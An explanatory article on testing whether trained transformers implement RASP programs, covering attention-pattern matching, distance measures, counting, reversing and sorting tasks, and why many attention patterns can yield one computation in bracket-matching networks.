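# Checking a candidate symbolic program against a trained transformer's internals

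## What a RASP program says about a transformer

Current large language models are built on a type of neural network called a transformer. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers are right, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a language for writing such procedures, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). It has a handful of operations that mirror what a transformer can do in one step. A person can write a short RASP program that reverses a string or sorts a list, and can then claim that a network trained on the same task computes its answers the same way.

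Testing whether a trained transformer implements a given RASP program is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on tasks with exact answers, such as reversing, counting, sorting and matching brackets. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) still called it an open question whether trained transformers implement simple programs. Their method often extracted such programs from small transformers, mainly those that also handled inputs longer than any in their training data.

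### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which in the tasks here are usually single letters, numbers or brackets. Positions count from 0, so in "abcde" the letter "a" is at position 0 and "e" is at position 4. For each position, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

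Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, using one or more attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query and a key at every position and scores each query against each key. The softmax function then turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern, a square matrix whose row *i* holds the weights that position *i* gives to every position. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the averages to the residual stream. If `x` is the matrix of residual vectors, one row per position, Lindner and colleagues write the pattern as `A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)` and the head's output as `A x W_OV`. The matrix `W_QK` determines which positions the head reads from, and `W_OV` determines what it copies from them.

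The other half is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. It applies the same small network to each position separately, so it can transform the information a position holds but cannot move information between positions.

In encoder transformers, every position can read from every other, while in causal transformers, which generate text, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP for encoders. The string-reversing program below needs an encoder because position 0 has to read the last letter.

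### The RASP operations

On an input of length *n*, a RASP program works with sequences of length *n* and *n* by *n* matrices. It starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on). Strictly speaking, these are functions that return a sequence for each input, called s-ops (short for sequence operators). Four kinds of operation build new sequences and matrices from existing ones.

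*Elementwise maps* compute a new value at each position from the values already there. On the input "abc", `indices + 1` gives [1,2,3] and `tokens == "b"` gives [false, true, false].

*Select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a true/false matrix called a selector. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is true when the comparison holds between key *j* and query *i*. On "abc", `select(indices, indices, <=)` is true in row 0 at column 0, in row 1 at columns 0 and 1, and in row 2 at every column, so each position selects itself and all earlier positions.

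*Aggregate* takes a selector and a sequence and, for each row of the selector, averages the sequence's values at the selected positions. With the selector just described and the values [10,20,30], it returns [10,15,20]. If a row selects a single position, aggregate returns that value unchanged, so it can copy letters as well as average numbers. A row that selects nothing gets a default value.

`selector_width` counts how many positions each row of a selector selects. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "hello", it returns [1,1,2,2,1], the number of times each letter occurs. Because aggregate only averages, Weiss and colleagues compute the count indirectly. They add position 0 to every row, average a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and invert the result to get the number of selected positions. For the first "l" in "hello", the row now selects positions 0, 2 and 3,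 so the average is 1/3 and the inverse is 3. Subtracting the added position leaves 2. At the "h", the same steps give 0 because the row already selected position 0, so a second aggregate must detect such cases and add the 1 back. If every input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that doesn't need to be counted, this correction is unnecessary and a single aggregate is enough.

RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so cannot repeat a step as often as a long input might require (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn*).

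### Which operation answers to which part

Each kind of RASP object has a counterpart in the network, so each line of a program amounts to a prediction about what the network contains.

| In the program | In the transformer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| selector | attention pattern of a head | in each row, equal weight on the selected positions and almost none elsewhere |
| aggregate | output of that head | the average of the named values |
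| s-op | part of the residual stream | a particular value at each position |
| elementwise map | feed-forward layer | the new value appears after that layer |
| order of operations | order of layers | a head sits in a later layer than the heads whose results it needs |

Under Weiss and colleagues' rules for layer order, every aggregate becomes an attention head placed after all of its inputs, and every elementwise map goes into the earliest layer where its inputs are available. Aggregates in the same layer that share a selector can share a head. Tracing a program this way gives a number of layers and heads that should suffice for the task.

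Lindner and colleagues, who built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, say only that RASP operations and transformer components "roughly correspond", and the differences matter for testing. A selector either includes a position or excludes it, whereas softmax produces graded weights. Softmax can also single out the highest-scoring position, which `select` cannot do because it judges each pair of positions separately. Weiss and colleagues needed a hypothetical extra operation, `select_best`, to describe the most efficient solution for matching two kinds of brackets. With elementwise maps, RASP can express more than a real layer can learn. It puts no limit on these maps because a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate practically any function, so one simple-looking line may demand more than a layer of modest size can learn. Zhou and colleagues restricted the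 language for this reason, and their version, RASP-L, also forbids arithmetic on positions.

The program also does not specify where in the residual stream an s-op is stored. Lindner and colleagues' compiler reserves separate directions for each s-op, but training does not enforce this separation.

Layer counts depend on the dialect too. Rush and Weiss (2023), in a blog post also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, use a Python version in which aggregation sums values instead of averaging them. This makes counting trivial, and they note that a program's layer count can be half what an averaging transformer needs.

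### Reversing "abcde"

The running example is the program that Weiss and colleagues give for reversing a string, written out here in four lines:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
opp     = length - indices - 1
flip    = select(indices, opp, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The selector `select_all` is true everywhere, and `indicator` turns true and false into 1 and 0. On "abcde", the indicator for position 0 is [1,0,0,0,0]. Every position averages these five numbers to get 0.2, and one over 0.2 is 5, the length of the string. A position could not get this length without reading from the others. Each position then subtracts its own index and 1 from the length to get `opp`, the index of the opposite position, which is [4,3,2,1,0] here. The selector `flip` matches keys against `opp`, so row 0 selects column 4, row 1 selects column 3, and so on down the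 other diagonal of the matrix. Each row selects exactly one position, so `aggregate` copies the letter at that position, and the result is "edcba".

| Step | Value on "abcde" | Where the program places it |
|---|---|---|
| indicator for position 0 | [1,0,0,0,0] | input encoding |
| `select_all` | weight 0.2 on every position | attention pattern, layer 1 |
| average | [0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2] | output of that head |
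| `length`, `opp` | 5 everywhere; [4,3,2,1,0] | feed-forward, layer 1 |
| `flip` | row 0 reads 4, row 1 reads 3, … row 4 reads 0 | attention pattern, layer 2 |
| `reverse` | [e,d,c,b,a] | output of that head |

The program needs two layers because `flip` depends on `length`, and computing `length` already takes an attention head. The effect on training is easy to check without looking inside the network. *Thinking Like Transformers* (GDR LIFT, 2025), a set of tutorial slides on RASP, reports that small transformers trained on strings of length 0 to 100 reached 99.6% accuracy with two layers after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and 39.6% with one layer after 50. This supports the idea that reversing takes two dependent steps, but we would expect the same gap with any other two-step method.

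### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a network "implements" this program may mean any of four things.

A RASP program and a transformer can have the **same outputs**, meaning that they give the same answer on every input in some set. Checking this doesn't require looking inside the network, and for some purposes it is enough. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to work on longer inputs than those in their training data when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. They call the conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that they are predicting behaviour without claiming that the learned weights resemble the program's.

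If a RASP program describes a transformer's attention, then for each selector in the program, the network has a head with a matching attention pattern. In a network that reverses strings, given the input "abcde", a head in layer 1 should spread its weight evenly, 0.2 per position, and a head in layer 2 should put nearly all of its weight on the reversed diagonal. A matching pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what information it moves. For example, the RASP program for the fraction of "a"s in a string uses `select_all` as `length` does, but averages a different sequence. Heads implementing these two computations would both return 0.2 on "abcde", but on "banana" the head for the fraction of "a"s would return 1/2 and the head for `length` would return 1/6.

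If the transformer computes the same intermediate values as the program, the residual stream after layer 1 should hold 4 at position 0 of "abcde", 3 at position 1, and so on. Matching these values is a stronger requirement than matching outputs, but later layers may still not use them.

If a transformer has the **same causal structure** as a program, changing one of the program's intermediate values has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the transformer's activations, the numbers it computes on a given input. For example, if `opp` at position 0 is overwritten with 2 instead of 4, the program returns "cdcba", with only the first letter changed. If `length` is set to 4 at every position, all the reading positions shift by one and the output is "dcba" followed by the default value. A transformer with the same causal structure would give the same altered outputs.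 *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) gives the formal theory for such comparisons, including a notion of graded faithfulness for a fit that holds only to a degree.

The ranking is rough. A network could hold and use all the right values while one of its heads attends to positions other than those the selector specifies. This seems to happen in the reversing network that Weiss and colleagues trained, whose first head favours the end of the string instead of covering it evenly.

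### Why the same outputs leave the rest open

Different programs can compute the same function. The GDR LIFT slides give two natural programs for the length of a string. One is the averaging trick above, which takes one layer. In the other, each position looks for its right-hand neighbour, the position that finds none marks itself as last, and every position then reads the index of the marked one. This takes two layers, because the marking has to finish before any position can read it. The reversing program still gives the right answer on every string if it uses this second method, but it then needs three layers in all. A two-layer network therefore cannot be running that version, but the architecture of a four-layer network rules out neither.

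A transformer can sort in at least three ways. The RASP program of Weiss and colleagues counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted order, and then moves it there. In "dkhs" the counts are 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the result is "dhks". Where the alphabet is small, a single head reading evenly from all positions can instead give every position the frequency of each letter, and each position then computes its own output letter locally. This bucket sort needs one layer, while the counting program needs two. Bakalova (2026), in a blog post on the extraction work, shows a program taken from a trained transformer that uses a third rule, where the selector favours the smallest item larger than the current one. On a list without repeats, all three methods produce the same sorted order, but almost all their intermediate steps differ.

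The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the correct output for every input in a finite set. It matches any correct program's outputs on that set, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the transformer's internals.

### What a testable hypothesis contains

A claim that a network runs a program is testable only if it specifies the program, its alignment with the network and a set of inputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for checking explanations of what a network does, has much the same requirements. It starts from a formal correspondence between a graph of the model's computation and a graph that a person can interpret, for a given behaviour on a given dataset.

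The program has to spell out the steps under test. A comment on the forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* illustrates this with sorting algorithms. A network that uses merge sort will fail the test if the hypothesis breaks quicksort into separate steps, but it would pass if the hypothesis had a single step labelled "sort". Similarly, a researcher can treat `length` in the reversing program as one variable or name the indicator, the average and the inverse separately. A network that computes the length another way fails the detailed version but may pass the coarse one.

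An alignment assigns each variable to the part of the network that is supposed to hold it. For the reversing program, it might place `opp` in particular directions of the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer, and `flip` in the attention pattern of a named head in layer 2. Without an alignment, there is nothing definite to measure, and a bad result can always be explained away as having looked in the wrong place.

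The input set matters because programs that differ in general can agree on a narrow range of cases. On five-letter strings, `opp = 4 - indices` works without computing the length, so the whole program needs only one layer. This shorter program agrees with the full one on every five-letter string but fails on "abcd". Training data can favour such shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number up to another. Transformers trained on sequences of varied lengths counted correctly up to about twice the training length, while those trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize to longer ones at all.

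## Comparing learned attention patterns with a program's selectors

A selector is the easiest part of a candidate program to check against a network because it has the same shape as an attention pattern, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it could read from. This comparison dates to the paper that introduced RASP, in which Weiss and colleagues drew a program's selectors beside a trained transformer's attention patterns on the same input and judged by eye whether they agreed. A numerical comparison requires a few more decisions.

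### From a selector to a target pattern

The tester runs the program on an input and writes the selector as a matrix `S` of ones and zeros. A class review of the paper on the Bau Lab's website points out that the rows of this matrix need not sum to 1, whereas softmax makes every row of an attention pattern do so. The tester therefore divides each row *i* by `k_i`, the number of ones in it, to get the target pattern `T_ij = S_ij / k_i`.

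RASP's `aggregate` takes a plain average over the selected positions, so a matching attention head should give those positions equal weight and the others none. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) classes RASP's attention as "average hard" for this reason. A softmax head can come close to this pattern if, as Weiss and colleagues describe, the selected pairs have similar, high scores and the unselected pairs have strongly negative ones.

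In a causal transformer, the tester also has to set every selector entry to the right of the diagonal to zero before dividing each row by its sum. Lindner and colleagues apply this mask when they run RASP programs in causal mode, and they note that it changes what some operations mean. For example, suppose a program counts how often each letter occurs in "§aabbaabb", where "§" is the beginning-of-sequence token. Without the mask, the second "a" selects "§" and all four "a"s, so its target weight on each is 1/5. With the mask, it selects only "§", the "a" before it and itself, so the target weight is 1/3 and the program counts only the copies so far.

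### Measuring the distance

The tester then compares the target with the attention pattern `A` of each head that might implement the selector. For example, without a mask, the target row for the first "a" in "§aabbaabb" is 0.2 on the start token and on each "a", and 0 on each "b". Suppose head X gives 0.24 to the start token, 0.18 to each "a" and 0.01 to each "b", head Y puts all its weight on the start token, and head Z spreads its weight evenly over the nine positions.

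| Measure for one row | Formula | Head X | Head Y | Head Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean squared error | `(1/n) Σ_j (A_ij − T_ij)²` | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.0099 |
| share of attention on selected positions | `Σ_j S_ij A_ij` | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | `Σ_j T_ij ln(T_ij / A_ij)` | 0.048 | infinite | 0.59 |
| total variation distance | `½ Σ_j abs(A_ij − T_ij)` | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

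For head X, the squared errors are 0.0016 on the start token, 0.0004 on each of the four "a"s and 0.0001 on each of the four "b"s. They add up to 0.0036, so the mean over the nine positions is 0.0004.

The share of attention on selected positions is the easiest of these numbers to explain, but it can miss failures. Head Y scores a perfect 1 because it never attends to a wrong position, even though it ignores every "a" and cannot count them. Mean squared error shrinks as inputs get longer. If a selector picks one position out of 100 and a head attends evenly to all of them, the error is only 0.0099, although the head has learned nothing about the selector. Weiss and colleagues multiplied a squared error of this kind by 100 in training because it was so small.

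The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, grows without limit as a head's weight on a position it should select approaches zero, so a few such rows can dominate an average. Total variation distance, the fraction of the weight that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across input lengths. With either measure, it helps to report the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly, for comparison.

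The shortcut `opp = 4 - indices` produces the same `flip` pattern as the full program on every five-letter string, so checking one row, or even one input, is not enough. The tester should average over many inputs, including some where rival programs select different positions. Checking the worst rows also helps, because a head can follow the selector on most rows and fail on a rare kind of input.

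### Empty rows and interchangeable heads

Some rows of a selector may select nothing. The program for one of the tasks below has a selector in which each position selects earlier copies of its own token. On "hello", only the second "l" has an earlier copy, so four of the five rows are empty. RASP uses a default value for these rows, but a softmax head's attention weights must sum to 1 in every row.

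The program next averages a constant 1 over the selected positions and returns 0 if there are none. A real head that averages a constant 1 outputs 1 wherever it attends, so its output is the same whether or not the search finds a match. To output 0 when the search fails, the head needs to attend to a position with the value 0, which can be a start token. Weiss and colleagues mention a similar idea about BERT, an earlier language model. Many of BERT's heads often attend to separator tokens, and other researchers had guessed that these heads were effectively doing nothing.

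A tester can leave empty selector rows out of the average and report how many there were. A better option is to specify in the program where attention goes in those rows, for example by having each one select the start token, so that the program makes predictions about them too.

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads together with all their weights doesn't change the layer's output. The same pattern can therefore end up in head 0 in one training run and head 1 in the next. To match heads to selectors, the tester computes the distance between every selector and every head, leaves out heads in layers that come too early for the program, and picks the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance. It is best to choose the assignment on one set of inputs and measure the distance on another, because the closest of many heads will match fairly well by chance.

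Networks often have more heads than the program has selectors. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers that they could convert directly into Python programs. Their best models for sorting and reversing used three layers and eight heads, although the RASP solutions need only two layers and one head. Matching one head to one selector does not show that the remaining heads are idle. A one-to-one assignment can also miss a selector when two heads each cover some of its selected positions.

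### Counting with a start token

Weiss and colleagues found the clearest match on the task of counting how often each token occurs in an input that begins with a start token. The program needs only one head, which selects the start token at position 0 and every copy of the current token.

In "§aabbaabb", the letter "a" occurs four times. Each "a" selects the start token and all four "a"s, giving each a weight of 1/5. The head averages a sequence that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, so its output is the start token's weight, 0.2. The feed-forward layer inverts this and subtracts 1 for the start token, giving 1/0.2 − 1 = 4. In general, a token with *w* copies gives a head output of 1/(1 + *w*). Lindner and colleagues build this calculation directly into their compiler, as one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

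In Weiss and colleagues' tutorial slides, the head outputs 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.5 for "§hello". The recovered counts are 0 for the start token and 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 for the letters.

Since the head's output depends only on the weight on the start token, a small error there matters more than errors elsewhere. Head X in the table above put 96% of its weight on the right positions, but it gave the start token 0.24, and 1/0.24 − 1 is about 3.2, which rounds to 3. A network with head X could still count correctly if its feed-forward layer used a different conversion. If a head always gives the start token *r* times as much weight as each copy, the start token gets *r*/(*r* + *w*), which is still different for every count, so the feed-forward layer can learn which weight goes with which count. Such a network would run a slight variant of the program, and its attention would always differ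 somewhat from the target pattern even though its answers were all correct.

Without a start token, the same attention weight on position 0 can correspond to two different counts. In "aabbaa", each "b" selects both "b"s and position 0, so position 0 gets a weight of 1/3 and the correct count is 2. In "aaa", each "a" selects all three "a"s, including the one at position 0, so position 0 again gets 1/3, but the correct count is 3. This is why the program needs its second head when there is no start token.

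When Weiss and colleagues trained networks with only one head on this version, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 91.9%. A one-head program that skipped the correction would miscount only the letters equal to the first one. With their 26-letter alphabet and strings of up to 100 letters, these letters fill about 6% of positions, so the program could score about 94% despite this flaw.

### Eight tasks and two matches

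Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and worked out how many layers and heads each program needs. For each task, they then trained four transformers of exactly that size, one for each combination of two learning rates and two decay rates. The training set had 50,000 strings of 0 to 100 tokens, and the test set had 1,000. The training did not push the networks towards the programs.

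In double counting, the answer for each token is the number of distinct tokens that occur exactly as often as it does. In the most-frequent task, the network lists the distinct tokens from most to least common and fills the remaining places with start tokens. In the two bracket tasks, it labels each prefix of the input as balanced (T), unbalanced but still possible to complete (P), or illegal (F).

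| Task | Example | Layers, heads per layer | Best of four | Average | Average with one layer fewer | Attention match reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reverse | "abc" → "cba" | 2, 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 23.1% | partial |
| count, with start token | "§aba" → §,2,1,2 | 1, 1 | 100% | not given | not possible | yes |
| count, no start token | "aba" → 2,1,2 | 1, 2 | 99.97% | 99.9% | not possible | none |
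| double counting | "§abbc" → §,2,1,1,2 | 2, 2 | 99.58% | 99.0% | 40.5% | none |
| sort | "§cba" → "§abc" | 2, 1 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.0% | none |
| most frequent | "§abbccddd" → "§dbca§§§§" | 3, 2 | 95.99% | 93.9% | 84.0% | none |
| brackets, one kind | "()())" → PTPTF | 2, 1 | 99.67% | 99.3% | 96.9% | none |
| brackets, two kinds | as above, with two kinds | 3, 1 | 99.85% | 99.7% | 98.8% | none |

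The program for two kinds of brackets uses the hypothetical `select_best` operation. In pure RASP, the program would need four layers and up to two heads per layer.

The best network exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, but the learned attention patterns fully matched the program's selectors only for counting with a start token, and half matched them for reversing. High accuracy in a network of the right size is therefore poor evidence that its attention follows the program.

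Removing a layer from the network tests whether a task needs the program's depth. Accuracy fell clearly on reversing and double counting. To check that the cause was the lost depth and not the lost heads, Weiss and colleagues also trained networks with one layer fewer but twice as many heads and a wider embedding. Reversing reached only 41.2%, while double counting recovered to 83.5%. The bracket tasks lost just a few points, so the depth of their programs is less of a constraint on what a network can learn.

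For counting with a start token, the paper shows a head's attention on "§aabbaabb" next to the selector, and the two look alike. But the "a"s and "b"s in this input come in pairs that repeat every four positions, so a head that followed only this spacing would produce the same picture. The tutorial slides compare the selector with a trained head on a less regular input, in which one letter occurs three times, two letters occur twice and two occur once. The network's perfect test score on random strings also rules out a head that relies on spacing alone.

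### The half match on reversing

On "abcde", the second-layer head of the reversing network matches the selector `flip`, with each position attending to its opposite. Weiss and colleagues write that, judged by eye, it "corresponds perfectly" to the selector. The program's first head should give every position a weight of 0.2 to compute the length. The trained head instead put more weight on the last position, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had learned another way to find the length.

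They did not work out what that way was, but a simple candidate is a head whose scores rise with the index. Softmax can pick out the highest-scoring position, so this head would concentrate on the last one. The index stored there is 4, and subtracting a position's own index from 4 gives its opposite, which is all that `flip` needs. The revised program would replace the line for `length` and keep the rest. Its first selector would put all of each row's weight on the last column, and a tester could measure the distance to that pattern as before. A heatmap with more weight towards the end of the string is consistent with this program, but it doesn't show that the head reads an index rather than something else.

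Weiss and colleagues' slides also show how imprecise a comparison by eye can be. The slides present the attention patterns of a two-layer reversing network and label the first layer with the name of the program's uniform selector, without mentioning a preference for the last position. The network may be a different one, or Weiss and colleagues may have described similar pictures differently. Reporting the distance between the attention pattern and the selector would have settled the question.

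Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, also read the result on reversing as only a partial match. In their own experiments, they trained one-layer transformers to reverse strings of "a"s and "b"s whose lengths fell in a range of only ten, such as 31 to 40. The networks were nearly perfect within that range and failed outside it. These are sequence-to-sequence models, which write out their answer one token at a time, so the results do not directly contradict the two-layer program. They suggest that the attention needed for reversing depends heavily on the length of the string and is hard to learn from a narrow range of lengths. Testing `flip` only on lengths from the training range could miss this.

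### Sorting without the program's selectors

Sorting is the clearest case of a network solving a task differently from the program. The RASP program counts smaller tokens in its first layer and moves each token to its place in the second. But one-layer networks reached 99.0% accuracy, close to the 99.8% of two-layer networks, and one-layer networks with two heads and a wider embedding reached 99.9%.

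Weiss and colleagues plotted the attention patterns of the one-layer networks and found them relatively uniform. They concluded that the networks were doing something like a bucket sort, the one-layer method that works when the alphabet is small (here 100 tokens).

A careless measurement could make a head that attends evenly to all positions look like partial support for the program. In a list of *n* items, the smallest item selects no positions, the next selects one, and so on up to *n* − 1. Averaged over the rows, the head therefore puts just under half of its attention on the selected positions. The same head would score only 1/*n* against `flip`. So a score of 0.5 can mean complete disagreement with one selector and strong resemblance to another.

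Besides the bucket sort, another alternative is a variety of heuristics instead of one rule. Friedman and colleagues found this in one of their learned sorting programs, which came from a model with two layers and four heads per layer, trained on sequences of at most eight tokens. The program was about 300 lines of Python and more than 99% accurate.

### Training a network to match

Weiss and colleagues next tested whether a transformer could use the programs' attention patterns at all. They trained one network each for double counting, sorting and the most-frequent task, using attention supervision, which adds a second term to the training loss. This term is the mean squared difference between each head's attention and the program's target pattern, multiplied by 100. They trained each network for 250 epochs, compared with 100 in the ordinary experiments. All three networks reached at least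 99% accuracy, and their attention patterns looked much like the programs' selectors.

Successfully training a transformer's heads to match the program's attention shows that a network of that size can represent this attention while solving the task. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same solution, because the supervised loss specifies where the heads should attend. On double counting, supervised training produced the matching pattern and reached 99.9% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 99.58% without it. Networks of the same size can solve the task with quite different attention, and theoretical work gives reasons to expect this.

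On the most-frequent task, accuracy rose from 95.99% with ordinary training to 99.9% with supervision. This suggests that the program describes a better solution than ordinary training had found, although the supervised network also trained for longer. On sorting, the supervised network reached 99.0%, compared with 99.96% for the best ordinary network, and used a smaller alphabet (52 tokens instead of 100). The program's attention pattern may be harder for a network to sort with. Both differences are uncertain because each task had only one supervised network.

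Attention supervision also leaves part of the program unchecked. The extra loss term controls where the heads read from but not which values they copy, so the supervised networks could still move different information than the programs do. In the most-frequent network, the second and third layers each had two heads, although the program needed only one per layer. Weiss and colleagues supervised one head in each layer and left the other free.

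### Beyond one picture per task

The comparisons of ordinary networks used heatmaps for single inputs, with no distance measure and no threshold for a match. Weiss and colleagues also did not report how many of the four networks per task had the pattern. The class review raises the open question of how often, and under what conditions, ordinary training produces a RASP program's attention patterns. It suggests generating random RASP programs, training transformers of matching size from many random starting points, and counting how often the patterns agree. That experiment would need a numerical measure, because thousands of heatmaps would be too many to judge by eye.

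*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) makes a partial comparison between learned attention and a program's selector, using one-layer transformers trained on a counting task with a start token. For each pair of tokens, the researchers computed the attention score before softmax at every combination of positions the two tokens could occupy, then took the standard deviation of those scores. The counting selector compares tokens and ignores their positions, so the scores of matching tokens should hardly vary with position.

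This check covers every placement of the two tokens, which a single heatmap cannot do. But it tests only whether the head ignores position, so a head that consistently attends to the wrong tokens would pass. A large deviation can also be harmless, because the scores for tokens that don't match can vary a great deal without affecting the attention pattern, as long as they all stay very low.

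## Why one computation can come with many attention patterns

A head's attention weights affect the rest of the network only through the weighted average they produce. At position *i* the head outputs `Σ_j A_ij v_j`, where `v_j` is the value it reads from position *j*. If the weights change without changing this sum, nothing in later layers changes. Requiring a head to match a program's selector is therefore stricter than requiring it to compute what the program computes.

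### Moving weight between equal values

In the counting program on "§aabbaabb", the value is 1 at the start token and 0 at every letter, so only the start token's weight of 0.2 affects the output. Suppose a head keeps that 0.2 but puts the other 0.8 on the last "b" instead of spreading it over the "a"s. Its output is still 0.2, which the feed-forward layer turns into 4, but its total variation distance from the target pattern is 0.8, the same as that of head Y, which could not count at all.

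In general, a row of *n* attention weights has to sum to 1 and reproduce the head's output. If the values span *r* dimensions, these requirements impose at most *r* + 1 linear conditions. That leaves at least *n* − *r* − 1 independent ways to shift the weights, as long as no weight goes negative. Here *n* is 9 and *r* is 1, which gives 7.

A head that has to work on every input can use fewer attention patterns. In a one-layer network, the attention score between two positions depends only on those two positions. If a counting head put any weight on letters other than the one it counts, the start token's share of attention would depend on the length of the string as well as on the count. This may be part of why Weiss and colleagues found their one clear match on counting.

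### Brackets without a stack

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies a task that leaves much more freedom in the attention patterns across inputs. A Dyck language consists of the correctly nested strings over *k* types of bracket, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and the bounded version allows only strings whose depth never exceeds a limit *D*. A causal transformer learns to predict the next bracket. After "([]", the only legal closing bracket is ")".

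The obvious candidate program uses a selector to pick the last bracket still open and an aggregate to copy its type. Wen and colleagues call the corresponding attention pattern "stack-like", after the last-in, first-out list that a conventional parser keeps. Earlier researchers had reported such patterns in trained heads.

A network can also get the answer by cancellation. Let the value of "(" at depth 1 be `p = (1,−1,0,0)`, the value of "[" at depth 2 be `q = (0,0,1,−1)`, and the value of the start token be zero. The table gives the last position's attention on "§([]" for three heads. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean from each head's output and rescales the result to length 1.

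| Head | Weight on § | on ( | on [ | on ] | Value of ] | Output | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stack-like | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | any | `p` | `p/√2` |
| uniform | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | `−q` | `p/4` | `p/√2` |
| tilted | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | `−3q` | `p/6` | `p/√2` |

In the uniform head, "[" and "]" contribute `q/4` and `−q/4`, which cancel. The tilted head gives "[" three times the weight of "]", but its value for "]" is three times as large, so the pair cancels again. Normalization then removes the difference in scale, so the later layers receive the same vector from all three heads. The tilted head's heatmap would be misleading because its largest weight is on a bracket that has already been closed and doesn't affect the answer.

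### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues prove that this kind of cancellation is what an optimal two-layer transformer needs. They assume a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Write `e(x)` for that output and `s(x, y) = e(x)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q e(y)` for the score that a position holding bracket `y` gives to a position holding `x`. The balance condition is that, for every matching pair and any two closing brackets `y1` and `y2` that leave something open,

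`s(open, y1) − s(close, y1) = s(open, y2) − s(close, y2)`.

The balance condition requires the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner to be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. If the second layer's values are nonzero after mean subtraction, every network that predicts optimally at all lengths satisfies this condition. Conversely, if the first-layer outputs are linearly independent, any balanced set of scores can be optimal with suitable values and a large enough feed-forward layer.

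The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string. In the example, suppose the tilted head had the value `−q` for "]" instead of `−3q`. Before the softmax rescales the weights, each "[]" pair would add `3q − q = 2q` to the sum. After ten such pairs the sum would be `p + 20q`, and after many more the normalized output would be nearly `q/√2`, whatever the first bracket was. But the correct answer depends on the first bracket, so each pair must add exactly zero.

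The condition leaves most of the attention pattern undetermined. With two bracket types and a depth limit of 4, there are 16 kinds of bracket to attend to and 6 kinds of closing bracket that leave another bracket open, giving 96 attention scores. The condition fixes 40 of these in terms of the other 56, which a designer can choose freely. Positions that hold an opening bracket can attend to anything, because the last open bracket is the one they hold.

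Uniform attention in both layers also works. In the first layer, a head that assigns +1 to opening brackets and −1 to closing ones outputs the depth divided by the number of positions. The start token supplies a second number with the same divisor, and normalization removes the divisor, leaving the depth. The second layer then cancels matched pairs as in the table. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention frozen to uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

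The theorem has limits that matter for real networks. Its construction uses a six-layer feed-forward block, much deeper than the usual two layers, though Wen and colleagues think they could shrink it. It also normalizes the head's output before adding it to the residual stream. The standard GPT layout adds the output first, and the head's contribution fades as the string grows, so the balance condition no longer guarantees correct answers at every length. A second theorem covers training on strings of limited length and shows that the leftover from a matched pair must shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the length. But it assumes a very small loss, below roughly 10⁻³⁹ for two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and even odds of opening or closing, because the network has to be nearly right on even the least likely string.

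### What training produced

These results don't show that ordinary training finds the unreadable solutions, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a depth limit of 4. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like.

To compare training runs, they summed the squared differences between two networks' attention patterns on the same input, then averaged this sum over pairs of runs with different random starting weights. A row adds 2 to the sum if the two networks put all of its weight on different positions.

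| Second-layer attention | One complete string | Unfinished strings |
|---|---|---|
| standard first layer, linear position encoding | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| standard first layer, no position encoding | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| minimal first layer | 0.24 | 0.34 |

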